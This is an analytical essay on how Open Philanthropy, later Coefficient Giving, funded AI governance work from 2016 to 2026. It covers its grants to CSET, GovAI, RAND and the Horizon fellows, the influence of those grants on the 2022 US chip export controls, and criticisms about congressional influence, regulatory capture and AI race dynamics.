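Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, explained the wider strategy in 2020. He defined AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will influence AI's effects on society. The definition covers both treaties and a company's rules for releasing a model. He wanted to fund both research into good governance and practical efforts to get companies and governments to adopt it.

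His favourite precedent came from the end of the Cold War. When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, pointed out that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of about 25,000 weapons, they could lose 250. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force that produced a report on the danger by Ash Carter and others. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his co-authors to meet Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

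Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". He and Lugar built a consensus in the Senate within about a month, and the law that followed provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

The foundations' share of the credit is less clear than this summary suggests. According to a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The report may have improved the law or sped its passage without being the reason it existed. Muehlhauser also said he was using the story only to show how much the governance of technology can achieve, not to suggest that AI resembled stray warheads or that arms control for AI was urgent.

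### Four kinds of work

Muehlhauser judged a project by whether it might improve the outcome of transformative AI, not by whether the people doing the work cared about transformative AI themselves. This gave him many more projects to choose from, since he thought few people in AI governance shared his focus, because most governments and companies don't plan that far ahead and the subject was very speculative.

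The grants mostly paid for four kinds of work:

- Research on how AI might develop, which abilities could change the world, and which policies would help. The main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, known as GovAI, which began at Oxford.
- Research and advocacy for goals that staff had already decided were good, such as better methods for establishing that an AI system is reliable.
- Help for people entering the field, including scholarships and career advice.
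- Training and advice for governments and companies, from CSET and from the Wilson Center's seminars for congressional staff.

In the version on Coefficient Giving's site, Muehlhauser also lists work he had found helpful, whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded it. The list includes studies of how rivals might cooperate on AI, proposals for managing competition to reduce accidents, and data on who makes advanced computer chips. He suspected that each had improved the odds of a good outcome, but presumably very slightly.

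### When success might do harm

AI policy has few goals that almost everyone agrees on, as they did in 1991 about having fewer stray warheads. Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less bitter by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to prepare. He called this problem sign uncertainty, because the funder doesn't know whether the result will be positive or negative.

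He illustrated the effect with a hypothetical $1 million grant that has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.

Now suppose the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40 percent chance that it achieves nothing. The expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it has become half as good a use of money. Other chances of harm give these results:

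| Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost of each unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 10% | 30 units | $33,000 |
| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | None | No expected benefit at any price |

A hits-based funder can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing but far fewer that backfire, because a harmful grant wastes money and also cancels the good that another grant has done.

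Research can be very valuable here, even if it has no direct effect on the world. If a study could reliably identify harmful grants in advance, a funder facing a 20 percent chance of harm would cancel one grant in five. It would then spend an average of $800,000 on grants and expect the full 40 units of benefit. If the study cost $200,000, each unit would again cost $25,000. No real study of AI policy is that reliable, but even a fairly good one could pay for itself.

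Muehlhauser was unsure whether an intervention would do good or harm more often in governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, including technical alignment research. This uncertainty explains the slow start of governance funding better than the high cost of machine learning research does. In 2020 he still had no concrete list of policy goals, because his views about their likely effects kept changing. Meanwhile, he could fund researchers and advisers who would be useful under many different policies. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a well-trained adviser may still recommend the wrong thing.

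### Building a field

The number of grants rose quickly once this strategy was in place. Muehlhauser's list has 17 grants for 2020, and he estimated that in 14 of them more than 90 percent of the money went to governance. Only seven of the grants from 2015 to 2018 met that threshold. The new recipients included the World Economic Forum, RAND and a security research centre at Stanford.

Open Philanthropy also started to pay individuals directly. In 2020 it offered money to people who wanted to study for or explore careers in AI policy, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support*. Scholarships were one way to address Dewey's complaint, three years earlier, that strategy had no equivalent of the doctoral students in machine learning.

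Other money went to institutions that could employ them. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI about $2.5 million over two years for research and for training newcomers. GovAI received another $3 million in general support in 2025, which Good Ventures lists as two grants. According to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, $11.5 million over two years went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on standards, international agreements and control of computing power. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million to the Center for Responsible Innovation and $636,000 to the Tony Blair Institute, which planned papers, round tables and policy briefings.

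Matheny, meanwhile, had become president of RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend as he chose, and he used some of it for technology policy training. It later gave another $6 million on the same terms, and reported that he had allocated it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2019 that CSET depended too much on Matheny, but it continued to support CSET after he left.

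Some governance grants come from other parts of the budget, which makes the field look smaller than it is. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* records about $2.3 million for two research fellowships on AI risk and a conference on technical AI governance. The money came from a fund for training people to work on global catastrophic risks, not from the governance programme.

### An open invitation

Open Philanthropy gave the earliest governance grants mostly to people its staff already knew. In July 2024 it invited anyone, anywhere, to propose projects (*Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*). Applicants could start with a form meant to take no more than an hour, and more than 20 other donors had said they were interested in hearing about good projects.

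Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* asks for work in six areas:

| Area | Example of the work |
|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Ways to test models or monitor the use of computing power |
| Policy development | Proposals detailed enough for a government to debate and carry out |
| Frontier company policy | Outside audits and rules for reporting incidents |
| International AI governance | Cooperation between the most important states |
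| Law | Liability and antitrust |
| Strategic analysis and threat modelling | Forecasts of how fast AI will improve and how it could cause a disaster |

The request gives deliberate misuse and loss of control as its two examples of what could go wrong. Races and wars are not among the examples, though the fourth area would cover agreements to prevent them. The funder refused projects without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, which ruled out much of what others call AI governance.

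The rules also reflected uncertainty about whether a project would do good or harm. Applicants had to show that they understood how their projects might do harm, but listing every conceivable danger did not count in their favour. First grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient Giving closed the request for proposals in January 2026 because it wanted its staff to spend more time looking for gaps in the field themselves.

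### Visibility, safeguards and capacity

In their 2025 essay, Open Philanthropy's leaders sorted the AI programme by its three aims, which Coefficient Giving calls visibility, safeguards and capacity.

Visibility means knowing what AI systems can do and where they are heading. It includes forecasting, good journalism and, above all, model evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. Safeguards include technical defences, such as methods to prevent model theft, and policies, such as a company's promise to take specific precautions if its model reaches a certain level of ability. Capacity means having enough skilled people and organisations, so it covers the fellowships and career advice that Open Philanthropy had been funding for years.

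This arrangement makes sense for a funder that cares about results, but it makes the governance money harder to trace. Tests of whether a model can help plan a cyberattack need machine learning researchers, and a government might use their findings to decide whether a company may release the model. The governance request for proposals includes evaluations, which also took a large share of the technical money. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) counted $28 million in technical safety grants for the year up to October and classed 68 percent, about $19 million, as work on evaluations and benchmarks.

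The essay also shows how far the funder had moved from its early fear of premature regulation. By 2025 its leaders thought governments had policy tools they "can and should use right now". They praised proposals, including California's SB 53, to make large developers adopt safety practices, but remained sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms, which they often found too restrictive.

By October 2025 the governance team had a list of policy goals of the sort Muehlhauser lacked in 2020. Coefficient Giving's job notice *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* gives four initial goals for American policy: more transparency about the abilities of the most advanced systems, security standards for those systems, tests for national security risks, and government institutions better able to anticipate such risks.

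These goals are less likely to backfire than a general attempt to speed up or slow down AI, because they mostly help people find out about a danger or protect themselves from it. But they still carry some risk, since transparency about who is ahead can make a race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

### Separating governance from technical work

Coefficient Giving's governance team moved more than $140 million in 2025, according to the organisation's 2026 hiring notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, which provides the best figure for governance. The organisation gave over $1 billion to all causes that year, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so governance received roughly a seventh of the total.

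Its share of the AI money is harder to work out. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published later in 2026, gives these totals:

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

The announcement describes the AI work in the first row as technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but doesn't specify whether this includes governance grants. If it does, the governance team accounted for about 40 percent of the $351 million in 2025. If it doesn't, the total for AI was about $491 million and the governance team's share was 29 percent.

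Both figures are far above the share in 2016 and 2017, which was roughly 5 percent, or 11 to 16 percent excluding the OpenAI grant. The comparison is rough because the governance team also funds some technical work, such as computer security research, and fellowships like ERA's are funded from elsewhere. The first error overstates governance's share and the second understates it, and they are probably too small to explain the whole increase.

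Biosecurity includes some of the work on misuse. The team that funds it tries to prevent people from deliberately causing pandemics, with or without AI. A grant for protective equipment might therefore do more to reduce the misuse risk Karnofsky described than many AI policy grants, but it would not appear in any total for AI governance.

### A billion dollars in a year

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its giving had been much slower until 2025. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, its programme page listed a total of just over $450 million for a decade of work on AI risk.

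The 2026 total is hard to reconcile with the organisation's expected giving across all causes. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected it to give $2 billion that year, with about half going to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including AI, biosecurity and farm animals. This may be because the AI figure counts commitments, so a three-year grant would appear in full in the first year.

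Technical research may have gained more than governance from the surge. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than the governance team's reported total for 2025, if that total was close to $140 million. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that is useful to both technical researchers and governments, got $68 million over three years.

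For governance to keep its share of a $1 billion AI portfolio, governance grants would have to reach about $400 million in 2026. This is possible, since the governance team said in 2025 that it wanted to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But the grants that Coefficient Giving highlighted suggest that governance may be getting a smaller share of a much larger total.

Coefficient Giving is in a hurry for two reasons. Its staff think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, so long projects have to start now. They also expect other donors to become rich from AI. According to TNW, Berger told an interviewer that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Organisations that already have staff and plans will be better able to use that money than those starting from nothing. If the share sales disappoint, though,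 some of these organisations may have grown too large for donors to sustain.

The governance programme split in July 2026. Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster scientific and industrial progress, took over American AI policy. Muehlhauser kept the rest, and his team was renamed "AI Governance & International Policy", according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

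Watney's team wants to build institutions and alliances that can survive a change of party in Washington. Each new grantmaker should allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. Earlier in 2026, the governance team also advertised for someone with experience running or funding political advocacy, a big change from the early grants, which funded seminars and academic research.

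The international work deals more directly with races between states. The same hiring round included a post for a China specialist, fluent in Mandarin, to support Chinese work on AI safety and useful cooperation with the West. Another post covered the theft and sabotage of AI systems and secure ways for outsiders to inspect them. This work could help with both misuse and races, because a stolen model gives a criminal or a rival state abilities that the model's developer meant to restrict, and governments can't keep a treaty for long without a way to check compliance.

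Coefficient Giving described its main shortage as people, not money, much as Karnofsky had in 2016. It has responded partly by making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety.

Making grants quickly is easier to justify in mathematics than in policy, where a mistake is more likely to do harm. In Muehlhauser's example, if a hurried review raised the chance of harm from 10 to 20 percent, the expected benefit of each grant would fall from 30 units to 20. The funder would then have to make 50 percent more grants to do the same amount of good.

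## How much of this did the early framing cause?

Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early AI governance field, and several people it supported later shaped American policy. It is much harder to show that the 2016 case changed the outcome. Karnofsky took many of his ideas from others, governments had their own reasons to care about AI, and a funder with a different list of risks might have backed the same experts.

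### What later documents took from 2016

When Open Philanthropy explained CSET's founding grant in 2019, it referred readers to the 2016 case and repeated the distinction between unintended consequences and deliberate misuse. A year later, Muehlhauser took the term "transformative AI" from Karnofsky's post and used it to decide which governance work to fund. Open Philanthropy's leaders still cited the 10 percent estimate in their 2025 essay.

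These references show that staff kept using the framework, though any funder is likely to cite its own earlier writing. The more specific argument for CSET, that officials cared too much about technological superiority, came from Richard Danzig. According to Coefficient Giving, the leaders also wrote in 2025 that they had expected advanced AI to cause "intense economic and military competition". Dewey had expected this in 2017, but Karnofsky barely mentioned it in 2016.

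The framework probably had its clearest effect on which projects Open Philanthropy turned down. Without Muehlhauser's requirement that a project have some chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI, the funder would probably have spent more on problems such as biased algorithms. Its leaders say they still supported many people who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies.

### From funder to grantee to government

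Helen Toner's career connects the funder with two of its main grantees. At Open Philanthropy she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, before joining CSET's founding team. Allan Dafoe started as a grantee, led the Oxford center that became GovAI, and later joined Google DeepMind.

People trained at GovAI have since gone on to work for many other employers. Its 2025 annual report lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went that year.

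CSET sent people into government sooner. Jason Matheny, its first director, went to the White House in 2021 to oversee technology policy. Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the National Security Council and then became the White House special adviser on AI (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, joined the council too and later became the Commerce Secretary's main adviser on AI (Institute for Progress, *Saif Khan*). He now works at the Institute for Progress, the think tank Caleb Watney co-founded.

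These careers are weaker evidence of the funder's influence than they seem, because Open Philanthropy chose people whom officials already respected. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency, and Buchanan was a Georgetown professor with a book on cybersecurity. Either might have entered the administration without CSET. GovAI dates its work to 2016, so Dafoe had also started before his first Open Philanthropy grant in 2017, though the grant probably helped the programme grow faster.

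### Whose money was it?

Some of the field's most important organisations relied heavily on one funder:

| Organisation | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Other money on record |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2019–2025 | More than $100 million | $2 million from the Hewlett Foundation |
| GovAI, up to July 2022 | Nearly $3 million | More than $770,000 from two funders |
| Horizon Institute, 2022–2024 | $11.9 million | $18.1 million, mostly from donors whose names aren't public |

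The Hewlett money, described in the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program*, paid for two years of work on AI and cybersecurity at $1 million a year, while Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CSET averaged $11 million a year. Hewlett made its grant ten months after the founding grant, when Open Philanthropy had already paid to create the think tank.

GovAI got roughly 80 percent of its listed funding from Open Philanthropy, according to figures in the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Most of the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

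The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and finds them temporary jobs in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was its first funder, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show about $30 million in gifts. Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave 40 percent of this, and 59 percent came through donor-advised funds, which pass on gifts without publicly naming the original donor. The share from Tuna and Moskovitz could therefore be anywhere from 40 percent to nearly all.

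A grantee that got a large share of its funding from Open Philanthropy depended on it, but other donors might have paid if Open Philanthropy had not. Donors often hold back when they expect a rich funder to cover the cost.

### Other reasons the field grew

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said of his broader thesis about AI, "It's not my idea at all". He attributed more than half of his change of mind since 2014 to learning what people could do about the risks, and close to half to the progress of deep learning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had also helped to persuade him, as it had persuaded others. The book and deep learning could therefore have drawn money and researchers to the subject even if Karnofsky had never written about it.

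The Future of Life Institute was already distributing Elon Musk's gift when Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant. It also supported Dafoe while he was at Yale. The institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) lists $276,000 for research on Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, and ways to verify international agreements. Dafoe's research on these questions therefore had at least one funder besides Open Philanthropy, whose first grant to him was only slightly larger.

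Governments had other reasons to pay attention. In March 2016, two months before Karnofsky published his case, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In July 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, before CSET existed. China's plan is a much more likely explanation for official talk of a race than Karnofsky's single sentence on the subject.

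*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several groups that appeared within a year of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Eric Gastfriend said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, while Daniel Colson raised money for the AI Policy Institute from anonymous donors in technology and finance. But Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, and Colson had helped run a project to start such groups at every college. Effective altruism supplied people and ideas even to groups that didn't start with Open Philanthropy's money.

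### What would someone else have paid for?

Some interest in AI governance was almost certain by 2023, because politicians would have asked for advice about ChatGPT. The groups that Gastfriend and Colson founded show that other donors would have paid for some of that advice. By 2026 far more money was available. The Next Web reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion that year across all its causes.

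The early institutions are harder to explain without Open Philanthropy. Security think tanks would surely have studied China and military AI, and Dafoe could probably have continued on a smaller budget. But no other donor is known to have offered anything close to $55 million for an AI policy think tank in 2019. A similar one founded two years later might have done equally good research by now, but it couldn't have trained people for the administration that took office in January 2021.

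Alexander Berger makes a similar claim about Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help analyse the Hugging Face attack. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is plausible because companies have little reason to pay for independent scrutiny and, as Berger said, governments have struggled to keep AI safety staff. But other philanthropists might have provided the money, and because Redwood does technical research, we can infer little from it about policy work.

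### The chip export controls of October 2022

The best test of CSET's influence is the rule the Biden administration issued on 7 October 2022, which cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains that the rule also applied to foreign factories, because all high-end chips had some connection to American technology.

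CSET's first contribution was research. Khan studied who produced what in the chip supply chain and found that the United States and its allies had significant leverage over it, according to the summaries in CSET's *Saif Khan*. Muehlhauser included Khan's 2020 work in his list of helpful research. Khan also wrote a paper with Carrick Flynn on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* later cited that paper.

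This research mattered in an argument inside the administration, which Chivvis and Hsia reconstructed for the Carnegie Endowment in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026). Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever the United States did. They preferred to keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology, which would give Washington more leverage in negotiations. Studies by CSET and the National Security Commission on AI suggested that China would find it very hard to make its own chips, because it lacked the expertise to build the machines needed. If that was right, cutting off both chips and machines would set China back seriously.

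CSET's former staff also helped write the policy. Tarun Chhabra became the National Security Council's senior director for technology. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), several officials described him as a key architect of the controls. The council's technology team had settled on its approach by the summer of 2021. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called CSET and the commission "the two most influential" institutions outside government on the subject.

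Other people and events pushed in the same direction:

- The first Trump administration had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, to stop Huawei from getting around the restrictions.
- Chris McGuire, who worked with Chhabra to find the weak points in China's supply chain, came from the State Department and the commission, not CSET. He credited the Trump administration with showing that the legal tools worked.
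- Thomas Krueger had advised on export controls at the National Security Council since 2020, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*.
- The Pentagon worried that China's armed forces were catching up.
- In August 2022 China held large military exercises after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. One official said that this "enabled us to pull the trigger".

In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra traced the policy to Trump's first term, saying it began with the action against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. ChatGPT can't have been a cause, because OpenAI released it almost eight weeks after the rule.

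CSET clearly contributed, but nobody can say whether the controls would have happened without it. Suppose they had a 60 percent chance without CSET and a 90 percent chance with it. CSET would have been decisive in 30 of every 90 cases where the controls happened, or one in three. If the chance without CSET were 85 percent, CSET would have been decisive in only one in 18. The published accounts fit either figure. They also rely heavily on interviews with officials, who may overstate the importance of ideas they brought with them.

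The connection to the 2016 case, which left out the balance of power between states, is weaker still. Open Philanthropy didn't ask CSET to recommend any particular policy on chips.

### Paid advisers in Washington

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into AI regulation, and the three senators closest to him on the subject each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

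A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such posts, but critics saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Some feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from rules that would immediately restrain companies.

Supporters of the fellowships reply that Congress needs the expertise. Horizon's founders pointed to social media and the gig economy, which lawmakers had struggled to keep up with. Coefficient Giving says AI safety should remain bipartisan, and the fellows worked for both parties, since two of Schumer's three allies were Republicans. The sums were also small by Washington standards. Open Philanthropy gave $2.87 million for a technology policy fellowship in 2022, when five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying.

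But a full-time adviser in a senator's office may have more influence than a lobbyist who visits for an hour. Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but might not win a majority of votes. That works well for a vaccine charity, but it is less comfortable when the money pays for people who help write laws, because voters can't remove the donor. Public disclosure would help, and so would more money for Congress to hire its own experts. *Politico* showed that the funder had unusual access, but didn't identify a bill that would have been different without it.

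### Did the funder neglect present harms?

The complaint about distant risks is partly correct, because the funder focuses on worst cases and is sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. People who want rules against discrimination by AI, for example, may therefore find the funder unhelpful even when it isn't competing with them for attention. Matsakis thought there were good arguments against making an AI takeover the main focus of policy, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside this circle.

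Muehlhauser partly addressed this concern in 2020 when he wrote that much of the work he funded would concern "more immediate, tractable issues", provided it might also improve the long-run outcome. Firms' weak incentives to prevent catastrophes are also a good reason for one donor to specialise in preventing them, but a poor one for Congress to do so. The more of Congress's advisers one donor pays for, the more that donor's priorities matter.

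The line between present and distant harms has also moved. In 2023 a large wave of AI-driven hacking was still a forecast, but by late 2026 police were dealing with one. Work on misuse has therefore become easier to defend against this complaint than work on AI systems that escape human control.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Officials in the second Trump administration attacked the funder from the other side. In October 2025 David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and of causing a regulatory frenzy that hurt startups, Gizmodo reported. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

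The next month Sacks attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said had used $1 billion from Moskovitz and other donors to turn Americans against AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. He also cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

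The poll doesn't show that donors caused the difference. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers these donors emphasise. If he is right, a campaign to frighten Americans about human extinction has not worked very well. Weiss-Blatt's total includes money to study or reduce the risks, not only money for advocacy. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks and realise the benefits of AI.

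The narrower charge of capture deserves more attention. Coefficient Giving prefers safety rules for large developers, so they would burden Anthropic more than a startup. But its personal and financial ties to Anthropic are a problem. Karnofsky's wife is Anthropic's president, and if the company goes public, its newly rich staff may become some of Coefficient Giving's most important donors. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said his organisation didn't have the same personal stakes as the companies. That claim will be harder to maintain if Coefficient Giving comes to depend on Anthropic's shareholders.

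By January 2026, Sacks was warning that too much "pessimism" could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026). He thought Open Philanthropy was making the United States too cautious, while other critics thought it had helped start the race.

### Did the funder feed the race it feared?

These critics point first to the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky conceded on the Dwarkesh Podcast that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He denied that the grant had done more harm than good, citing the say it gave Open Philanthropy in OpenAI's early decisions.

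ChatGPT would probably have existed without the grant, since OpenAI later raised billions of dollars from investors. The grant's effect on OpenAI's reputation is harder to judge. Karnofsky's defence also can't be checked, because it depends on a hypothetical competitor. ChatGPT clearly accelerated public interest, and if it also accelerated the race, Open Philanthropy had at least a small part in that.

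The other criticism concerns national security. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned that talk of a race could help start one, and Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would make security officials less preoccupied with superiority. Yet in September 2022 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible."

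Officials made this change because they expected China to combine many older chips to match the computing power of newer ones, so a fixed gap between chip generations would offer less and less protection. The goal was still very close to the pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had warned about in 2019, and former CSET staff helped put it into practice. China responded to the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals.

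The funder's own position has become less clear. By 2025 its leaders wanted democracies to keep their advantage in AI, which fits the controls better than the 2019 warning did. The Biden administration also made some progress on the dangers of a race when Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The second Trump administration has since relaxed some of the controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. These sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but don't appear to be slowing China's effort to make its own chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. This somewhat supports the Treasury's old view that China would pursue independence anyway, though the earlier controls may have strengthened its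 determination.

The first Trump administration was already restricting chip supplies to hurt Chinese companies when CSET was new, so CSET probably did more to make the American effort effective than to start it. Making it more effective is still a serious criticism of a grant meant to reduce the danger of a race, because Beijing has more reason to fear falling behind if the United States is better at holding China back.
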